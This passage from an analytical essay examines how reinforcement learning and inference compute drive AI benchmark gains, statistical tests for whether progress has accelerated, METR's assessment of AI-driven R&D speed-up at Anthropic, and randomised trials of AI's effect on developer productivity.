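On MATH, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the base model's. The result covers one model from one company, and a straight line fits poorly when scores are close to 100%, although Ord found that curved lines gave the same overall picture. More importantly, the two gains aren't really separate. The base model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, so RL was also necessary for the gain that Ord assigns to length. His split is a good guide to who pays, because length adds to the cost of every answer, but a poor one to what would have happened without RL.

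Ord then used OpenAI's two charts to compare the returns from RL and inference compute. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised o1's accuracy from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope of the inference line. Ord therefore estimates that going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute, compared with 100 times as much inference compute. The 10,000 figure depends on rounding the slope to exactly half, since a rise of 33 points per hundredfold increase implies a factor of about 4,300. But a later OpenAI chart supports his estimate. Accuracy on a similar test rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute from early o1 training to o3.

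Such large increases were affordable because RL started out so small. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and each tenfold increase in RL brings the same gain:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09-fold |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8-fold |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5-fold |

According to Ord, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025, with as much compute for RL as for pretraining. He thought the other leading developers were close behind, and that one more tenfold increase would end the period when gains required little extra compute.

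Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL improves performance largely through longer outputs, but considers the 10,000-fold figure poorly supported. The figure is based on a few points read from charts without numbers, and better RL methods can change the slope. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the budget.

### Ceilings that move

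The best public evidence on RL methods comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) on the question. They fitted an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate R on maths questions it hadn't trained on:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is RL compute, R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With R₀ = 20%, A = 60% and B = 1, the success rate is about 24% at a tenth of C_mid, 40% at C_mid, 56% at ten times C_mid and 60% at a hundred times C_mid. The tenfold increases just before and just after C_mid each add about 16 points, and the next adds about 3.

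In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Different methods had different ceilings. In one experiment, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer answers and larger training batches also raised it, though they slowed early progress. A larger model outperformed the small one using a sixth as much RL compute, and had a much higher ceiling. A flattening curve therefore shows that one combination of model and method is nearing its ceiling, and a developer may be able to make further gains by changing either one.

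These curves apply to new questions of the kind used in training. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the curves also predict scores on other benchmarks. They fitted an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic axis to the first 200 steps of RL, then continued training to step 350, nearly double the compute. Over the first 200 steps the two fits were often almost identical, so a developer evidently can't use early results to predict how soon the gains will shrink. After that, a model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on maths and code flattened as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts for coding and planning tests were less reliable than those for maths.

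Cheng and colleagues also asked whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. On maths, RL usually raised the success rate of a single attempt but lowered coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a planning task called BoxNet, where the base Qwen model rarely succeeded, single-attempt success rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and coverage rose from 34% to 51%. The trained model used fewer different strategies per question, yet 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This suggests that RL may have added new strategies, but a strategy the base model uses once in 50 attempts would usually be missing from a sample of 16.

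Greater reliability is a real improvement for someone who gets one answer and can't check it, even if the base model could have found that answer somewhere in a thousand attempts. But RL alone is limited, because a model has to succeed occasionally before RL can reinforce the success.

### A one-time lift or a faster trend

Part of the gain from RL was one-time. Developers can introduce long reasoning only once, and they can't repeat a million-fold increase in RL compute that started from almost nothing. In November 2025, the publication Transformer reported that Epoch AI researchers thought spending on post-training couldn't keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year.

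OpenAI's early reasoning models fit this pattern. On the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o. Khatri and colleagues put the increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 at more than tenfold, but o3 scored only 6.5 points above o1. The introduction of reasoning seems to have raised scores more than the next large increase in RL compute did, though this comparison is rough because methods also changed and a point may not represent the same improvement across the index.

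Ord went further and suggested that, with RL near its limit, developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. Events in 2026 count against this: OpenAI's pretraining losses began to fall much faster, and Anthropic advanced the frontier with some models trained on less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including RL. Neither company needed close to another million-fold increase in RL compute. Cheng and colleagues also cite Meta's report that scores for its Muse Spark model, announced in April 2026, kept rising linearly with the logarithm of RL steps, although these scores were on training tasks.

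Longer answers can't explain all the progress since o1 either. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared successive Claude and GPT models at the same token budgets. The newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and on four they also used fewer tokens for the tasks they solved. This experiment can't separate the effects of better RL from those of better pretraining, but it shows improvement that isn't simply the result of using more tokens per task.

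RL therefore seems to have given performance an initial boost, followed by continued growth from several sources. Frontier scores began rising faster around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, which is consistent with this pattern but isn't enough to determine how much of the later growth depends on RL.

### Trading training for inference

If more inference can make up for less training, developers can choose how to divide compute between the two. Jones showed in 2021 that programs playing the board game Hex could match a better-trained opponent by searching further ahead. Ord, citing Jones and a later analysis by Epoch AI, estimates that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. Together with his estimate for RL, this implies that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining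 compute, like those that separated early generations of GPT. Because that figure is the product of two uncertain estimates, it is better read as a warning than as a forecast.

Whether the trade pays depends on how much people use the model. Snell and colleagues compared a small model that used extra inference with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. By the usual rules, training costs 6 FLOP per parameter per token and inference costs 2, and a model 14 times larger costs 14 times as much for both. For the same total compute, the small model can use k times as many tokens per answer, where

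k = 14 + 39 × (training tokens / tokens generated in use by the larger model)

If the larger model would generate ten times as many tokens in use as it was trained on, the small model can give answers 18 times as long for the same total training and inference compute. If the larger model would generate only a tenth as many tokens as it was trained on, the small model's answers can be about 400 times as long. Extra inference compute therefore suits models that people use rarely or only for a few valuable problems, while extra training compute suits a popular service.

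In the experiments, the small model often did better than the larger one on easy and medium questions. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped very little, and the larger model was the better use of compute. Brown and colleagues found that none of the Pythia models solved a single problem from a set of programming contests in 10,000 attempts. More samples can't help if the chance of success is practically zero. Even when the chance is higher, a weak method of choosing among the samples limits how far extra inference can substitute for a larger model.

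Under good conditions, extra inference compute can make up for a large difference in model size. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters, using a scoring model to guide its search, beat one with 405 billion on a set of contest maths problems. The best strategy depended heavily on the scoring model and the difficulty of the problem, so there is probably no single rate at which inference compute can replace model size across all tasks.

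### A score needs a budget

OpenAI's o3 is a clear early example of how much a model's score can depend on the inference budget. In December 2024 it scored 75.7% on a test set from ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles, using six samples per puzzle. It scored 87.5% with 1,024 samples per puzzle, which took about 172 times the compute and cost over $1,000 a puzzle. Both scores are accurate, but the higher one was realistic only for users with large budgets, such as governments and large companies.

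Many agent benchmarks have used budgets too small to reveal what the agents can do. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks. The software summarised earlier work when the model's memory filled up, and the model could submit as many as 999 answers. These were the average gains over the usual budget:

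| Benchmark | Usual budget | New budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and gains varied widely between models. Gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the budgets were already large. On a separate set of hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

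The researchers counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, so these scores again depend on somebody being able to recognise the right answer. This mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 9.3 points without it. Splitting the budget into ten separate attempts raised the average score on that exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but barely helped on FrontierMath, where a model needs a long run to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

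The token budget used in testing can change the slope of a trend as well as its level. Newer models usually pull further ahead when they have plenty of tokens, so a small fixed budget can make progress look slower than it is. Raising the budget with each generation makes progress look faster than it is, because part of the improvement comes from the extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing every generation at the same series of budgets and publishing the full curve of scores against budget.

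Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, lets agents work for days. The agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and hidden tests check that the new version produces exactly the same output. The leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, while many software benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task. In an earlier run, one agent worked for 19 days and cost $2,600. Soon after the benchmark's launch in June 2026, The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56% and that every model failed the most complex tasks.

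Agents with large budgets don't necessarily learn from practice as people do. Bogaart and colleagues describe another Epoch AI benchmark, EBR-bench, in which models play the same complex board game repeatedly. Epoch AI found little evidence that the models improved with experience.

### What a finished task costs

On MirrorCode, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week and the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid its software contractors before bonuses, the engineer would cost $4,000 to $68,000, or 16 to 270 times as much as the AI.

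The real saving is harder to estimate. The human time is a guess, the best versions still failed one of 2,001 tests, and the original code was probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they didn't seem to have memorised, but it can't rule out that memorisation helped somewhat. Failed attempts also cost money. If a $251 attempt succeeds a quarter of the time, a success costs about $1,000 on average, plus the cost of telling successes from failures. Checking costs little when the original program can supply the correct output, but most new software has no original to check against.

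The cost of a task is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token, so a task can get cheaper even when token prices rise. Epoch AI compares two models that both scored about 27% on FrontierMath. In April 2025 o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens, and in December GPT-5.2 used about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost roughly three times as much, but the total cost was about two-thirds lower.

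Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that. Some of this decline may not be real, because small models trained on the output of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use. Even so, the decline is a strong answer to Ord's worry that the inference cost of any given task will stay high.

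Lower token prices won't necessarily reduce total spending. If a new model makes it worthwhile to attempt tasks that need 100 times as many tokens, a tenfold fall in the price per token still leaves each of those tasks ten times as expensive as the old ones. The supply of chips also limits how quickly developers can offer longer reasoning to everyone. Transformer reports one estimate that OpenAI used 44% of its compute for inference in 2025. It also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected the company to have more than a million chips by the end of that year, about double the number at its start. Doubling the number of chips isn't enough to give the same users answers 30 times as long. The remaining factor of 15 has to come from faster chips, models that need less compute per token and shorter reasoning, or from giving inference a larger share of the compute, which leaves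 less for training the next model.

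## Testing whether progress has sped up

The best results on several capability measures have improved faster since 2024, when the first reasoning models arrived. Rapid gains over a few releases can be due to chance, and a lasting change in slope can come from the tests rather than the models. Statistical methods can account for chance fairly well, but they are much less useful for ruling out effects of the tests.

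### Fitting a line with a bend

The simplest check fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. If T is the date of the breakpoint, capability C at time t is

C = a + b₁t before T

C = a + b₁T + b₂(t − T) after T

A program tries different dates for T, finds the best-fitting slopes for each, and keeps the date and slopes with the smallest sum of squared errors. The ratio b₂/b₁ measures the change in pace, so a ratio of 2 means progress became twice as fast.

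A bent line can never fit worse than a straight one, since it becomes straight when b₂ equals b₁. Analysts therefore often compare the two using the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a fixed penalty for each adjustable parameter. With 20 models in the data, a bent line has to cut the sum of squared errors by about 26% to score better than a straight one.

Ho and colleagues tested a method of this kind on synthetic data, where they knew the right answer. They simulated models whose capability suddenly began to rise faster and benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily. They then generated noisy scores and estimated the capabilities from the scores alone. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slopes passed a threshold.

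With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress two to three months after it began. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and an eightfold increase in it made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. An eightfold acceleration was hardly easier to detect than a twofold one.

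The method's weakness is that it often raises false alarms. When the simulated data contained no acceleration, the method still detected one in 38% of runs on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If a real doubling began in 20 of 100 periods and the method detected all of them, it would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80 periods, so only 40% of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further. Real data are probably even harder to analyze, because developers train for benchmarks and testers change their scaffolds.

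### Which releases go into the fit

Most trend lines use only models that set a record when they came out. This is sensible for following the frontier, but a change in how often companies release models can look like a change in the pace of progress. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by one point a month. If the company releases a model once a year, the public record is on average six points behind the internal model. If it switches to monthly releases, the average gap falls to half a point, and the public record gains 5.5 points without any faster research.

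More releases also create more chances for a model to set a record by luck, as with the private versions that companies tested on Chatbot Arena. The line of record scores can therefore steepen just because developers release more models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests its conclusions on four versions of the same data. One version keeps only the record-setting models, and another keeps only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two replace the list of models with a daily series, so that a cluster of releases doesn't count as faster progress. One of these holds the record flat until a model beats it, and the other draws a straight line from each record to the next. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

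### The 2024 bend

In real benchmark data, Ho and colleagues found a breakpoint in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 units a year afterwards, or about 8 and 16 points a year on the ECI scale. This 1.95-fold increase fell just short of their twofold threshold, so by their own rule they had not detected an acceleration. Epoch AI later estimated that progress sped up by 90% on the ECI in April 2024 and by 40% on METR's time horizon in October 2024. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the time horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to four, a 75% increase in pace. All of these estimates show faster progress, but the size of the increase varies between analyses.

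April 2024 is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, but reasoning models could still be the cause. A fit made of two connected lines can't reproduce a sudden jump, so it may steepen before the jump happens. Every model that set a record on Ho and colleagues' scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison is a stricter test. It covers eight curves, ranging from a single straight line, through two-line fits and gently accelerating curves, to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Flexible curves tend to fit old data well whether or not they are right, so Epoch AI scored every curve on data that hadn't been used to fit it. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, measured the prediction error over the next six months, added one observation to the data used for fitting, and repeated the process. Then it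 dropped observations, one at a time or in blocks, to see whether a different curve would have predicted best.

Progress had sped up on three of the four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and an index that Epoch AI built from several maths benchmarks. On these, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI already knew how reasoning models had turned out when it chose to separate them, which gave the two-line fit some advantage. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the comparison is good evidence of a speed-up but can't establish its exact size or whether the pace is still increasing.

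The exception was an index based on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks, where a single straight line predicted best. Models on WeirdML get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a set-up that recent RL hasn't focused on. But WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the index could easily miss a real acceleration.

Even a real speed-up may be temporary. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* argues that if the faster growth came from scaling up RL, it can last only as long as RL keeps growing so quickly, probably not much more than another year. Even if growth then returned to its old pace, two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would leave time horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been.

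### Whether the benchmarks made the bend

Lewis suggests in *General capability* that both the ECI and the time horizon could bend upwards simply because newer benchmarks demand more reasoning than older ones.

Suppose models have always gained three units of reasoning and one unit of knowledge a year. An index that weights knowledge at 80% and reasoning at 20% will rise by 1.4 units a year. If newer tests reverse those weights, the index will rise by 2.6 units a year, 1.9 times as fast, even though neither ability is improving faster. The method behind the ECI does not prevent this. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight.

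If Lewis is right, the agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is much weaker confirmation than it looks, because the hardest tasks in both are largely programming, maths and other tasks that need long chains of steps. Epoch AI concedes part of this. Its three metrics that show acceleration mostly cover programming and maths, where a computer can check the answers and RL is easiest to apply, and it warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

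The speed-up in the maths index is harder to attribute to a shift from knowledge to reasoning, because all the questions are about maths. The shift could still matter somewhat, because the newer maths benchmarks also need longer arguments. The only bend in OpenAI's pretraining losses is in February 2026, so whatever changed in 2024 probably happened in training after pretraining and in the use of longer answers. That would be a real change in what models can do, but concentrated in the kinds of task that RL rewards.

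The most direct test would be to run models from 2022 onwards, under the same conditions, on a fixed set of knowledge and reasoning tasks, and then vary the weight given to each type. If the bend appears even when knowledge tasks carry most of the weight, Lewis's explanation is wrong. If it appears only when reasoning tasks do, the speed-up is narrower than it appears in the ECI. Refitting the index without maths and programming would take less work, but few benchmarks outside those areas have scores for enough old and new models. Tasks that people have to grade would be especially useful, because developers have had the most trouble applying RL to them.

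### Claude Mythos Preview as a single point

In early 2026 attention moved from the 2024 change in trend to Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared on 7 April, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from a chart of AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161, a gain that had previously taken around six months.

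Anthropic calculated how much the trend had steepened, and the answer depended on where it put the breakpoint:

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slope hardly changes, but the later one more than doubles because it depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's gain and the number of months over which the fit spreads that gain. Over two months, a 2-point error in a model's score changes the annual slope by 12 points.

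Claude Opus 4.7 then scored close to the old trend line, which Anthropic had fitted to eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 and which rises 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 points above the line, within the normal scatter, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it wasn't a frontier model and its score can't show where the frontier was heading. The score therefore doesn't establish that Mythos Preview was a fluke, or that having Mythos Preview in-house hadn't sped up Anthropic's research.

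The 5.8-point gap has several possible explanations. Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than Opus, and Anthropic may have spent more compute on training it. The AECI also includes many internal benchmarks with few links to public ones, which could have exaggerated the gap. Or AI assistance may have started to speed up Anthropic's research. A larger model would raise scores once, leaving new frontier models about 5.8 points above the old trend line, whereas faster research would keep widening the gap. But if the pace doubled, the extra gain would take about five months to reach 5.8 points, so scores would be similar under either explanation for much of 2026.

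In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used revenue as a cross-check. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81-fold. Revenue data has a composition problem too, since growth for the whole industry can speed up just because the fastest-growing company becomes a larger part of the total, even if no company is growing faster than before.

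### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Better evidence came from inside Anthropic. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held around fifteen interviews. They also had data on training compute, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

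METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It added that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. The main measurement behind this is the growth of the AECI since October 2025 relative to the earlier rate:

| Analysis | Growth relative to earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, from its document on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
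| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, range across other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The public models alone also fit a one-time jump at Mythos, so the unreleased models matter more than the small step from 1.7 to 1.9 suggests. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* calls a one-time jump a valid reading of the public data, though its author doubted it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of the unreleased models by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Outsiders can't test these models, and METR's own capability update two weeks later, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers only public ones.

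METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would make 1.9 too high, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's own series the better guide. The public ECI provides a rough check on the lower figure. Its record score rose 21 points in a year, from about 153 in November 2025 to 174 in November 2026. That is 1.5 times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI had estimated for reasoning models, but the rise is measured from just two models, and Epoch AI changed its fitting method in between.

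Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, lists other reservations that METR raised. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate general improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it is.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 therefore understates the uncertainty. It allows for scatter around the trend but not for decisions such as which models to include, which move the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9. All the estimates are above 1, though the lowest would mean that progress has barely sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up before starting the analysis, which makes wishful analysis a less likely explanation for the result.

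### What caused the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. More compute still improves models, but compute that keeps growing at the same rate adds about the same number of points each year, so it can't explain why the yearly total doubled. METR could check this against Anthropic's internal figures.

Public information supports the same conclusion. Ho and colleagues estimate that ten times the compute adds about 9 ECI points. If an AECI point is worth roughly as much, gaining an extra 14 points a year from compute alone would require training runs to grow thirtyfold every year on top of their existing growth. Growth that fast is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

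METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Much of the public evidence for AI's role comes from interviews and staff surveys. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging service, staff who used the most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure from a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't make a company faster by the same factor. If half of the work can't be sped up, such as waiting for training runs to finish, then doing the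 other half 12 times as fast makes the whole only 1.8 times as fast. A twelvefold self-report is therefore compatible with a doubling of progress or with a much smaller gain.

Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI mostly helped researchers and didn't yet replace them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

Compute for experiments could still explain a speedup even if training compute doesn't, and Tadepalli credits it with much of Anthropic's acceleration. Its effect is hard to separate from that of AI assistance, because agents that write and launch experiments increase the demand for compute. To estimate how much each contributed, an outsider would need to know how much research compute, staff and agent use grew over the same months, and Anthropic regards that sort of information as sensitive.

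### What Anthropic removed

At the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, but METR was free to publish its main conclusions and indicate which ones depended on redacted evidence. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

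Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded the same day. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes him as accepting that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" for going faster. The second reason is serious if faster progress is dangerous. But the redactions also leave the public with the least evidence on the question that matters most for forecasting, whether the acceleration will lead to further acceleration.

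An earlier disclosure gives some idea of how much information a public version can omit. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than two" and "about two" are both consistent with that figure, but "about two" would have been far more informative.

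METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference between 1.9 and 2 is well within the error of every measurement METR made, so a safeguard that depends on passing exactly 2 would be hard to apply even with honest reporting.

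### Google DeepMind's steadier trend

Google DeepMind reported a different result in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, much as Mythos Preview had at Anthropic, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

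The two companies' results may differ because Anthropic found better uses for AI in research or started from a slower period. But the companies also used different indices, and the choice of benchmarks can change a slope by as much as the gap between their results. The share of code written by AI is poor evidence for or against a speedup, since a company can automate most of its code-writing while people still choose the experiments and wait for the results.

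Google DeepMind's account has since become less clear. In an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. AI could be contributing a great deal to a steady trend if progress would otherwise have slowed, for instance because good ideas were getting harder to find. But an index could show the same straight line if AI were contributing nothing. To tell these cases apart, an outside group would need to run one fixed set of tests on both companies' unreleased models, with records of the staff, compute and AI agents used to develop each model.

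## Whether higher scores mean more useful work

The indices that rose faster after 2024 consist largely of tasks with complete instructions and answers a computer can check. Jobs also depend on things nobody wrote down, such as why an odd-looking piece of code has to stay. Clients may not know what they want until they see a first version. The work has to fit in with what colleagues are doing, and they have to be able to change it later, which few automatic tests measure.

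Someone also has to check the result, and this can use up the time the model saves. Suppose a job takes h minutes by hand, writing instructions for the model takes i minutes, and checking its work takes c. If the model succeeds with probability p, and the worker catches every failure and redoes it by hand, using the model takes i + c + (1 − p)h minutes on average. It saves time only if

p × h > i + c

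If a worker spends 5 minutes instructing a model on a one-hour job and 15 minutes checking the result, a model that succeeds 30% of the time adds 2 minutes to the worker's time, one that succeeds 50% of the time saves 10 minutes, and one that succeeds 80% of the time saves 28. If checking takes 30 minutes, the 50% model makes the worker 5 minutes slower. A benchmark score is at best an estimate of the model's success rate.

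### METR's developer trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR of how AI affects real work. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers used a simulated coin flip to allow or forbid AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

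Tasks took the developers 19% longer when AI was available, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers already knew them well. Becker and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment that found a 56% speed-up, in which programmers wrote a basic web server to pass tests they could see. The slowdown applies only to the tools of early 2025, but the warning about self-reports still matters, because developers who had just done the work were wrong even about whether AI had helped.

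METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together supplied more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18% (from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and the new developers' time by 4% (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both ranges include zero effect.

The raw figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Suppose every task takes an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if developers hold back half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving is only 17%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made people less willing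 to work without AI. Other developers ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for how much more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes a little further, describing the speed-up from newer models as material. The more cautious wording fits the data better. The change among the returning developers is encouraging, but there were only ten, and they may also have become better at using AI. METR is considering giving everyone fixed tasks. This would stop developers from holding back the tasks they want AI for, but would be less realistic than letting them choose their own work.

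Counting output doesn't require a comparison group without AI, but it has other problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, the lead author of METR's original time-horizon study, estimated the effect on research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, a standard economic formula gives a total output of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the old level.

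That calculation treats every line of code as equally useful. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for a factor near the middle of that range brings Kwa's estimate down to about 2. Researchers may also write barely useful programs because they are now so easy to write. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it. The eightfold figure is therefore good evidence that coding has changed a great deal, but much weaker evidence about how much more research gets done.

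### Passing the tests and passing review

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, yet developers who used it and similar models were slower on tasks of roughly that length. To find out why, METR (2025) had the model attempt 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects by itself. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the hidden tests 38% of the time (±19 points), which is about what its time horizon would predict. But METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged none ready to use.

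Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke the project's formatting or typing rules. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix one of these four, and 42 minutes to fix a submission from the full set. Both figures are well below 1.3 hours, so these estimates suggest the model should have saved time, but in the trial it didn't. One reason for the difference may be that METR made its estimates by comparing each submission with a finished human solution. A developer with a new task has no such solution and must first find out what is wrong.

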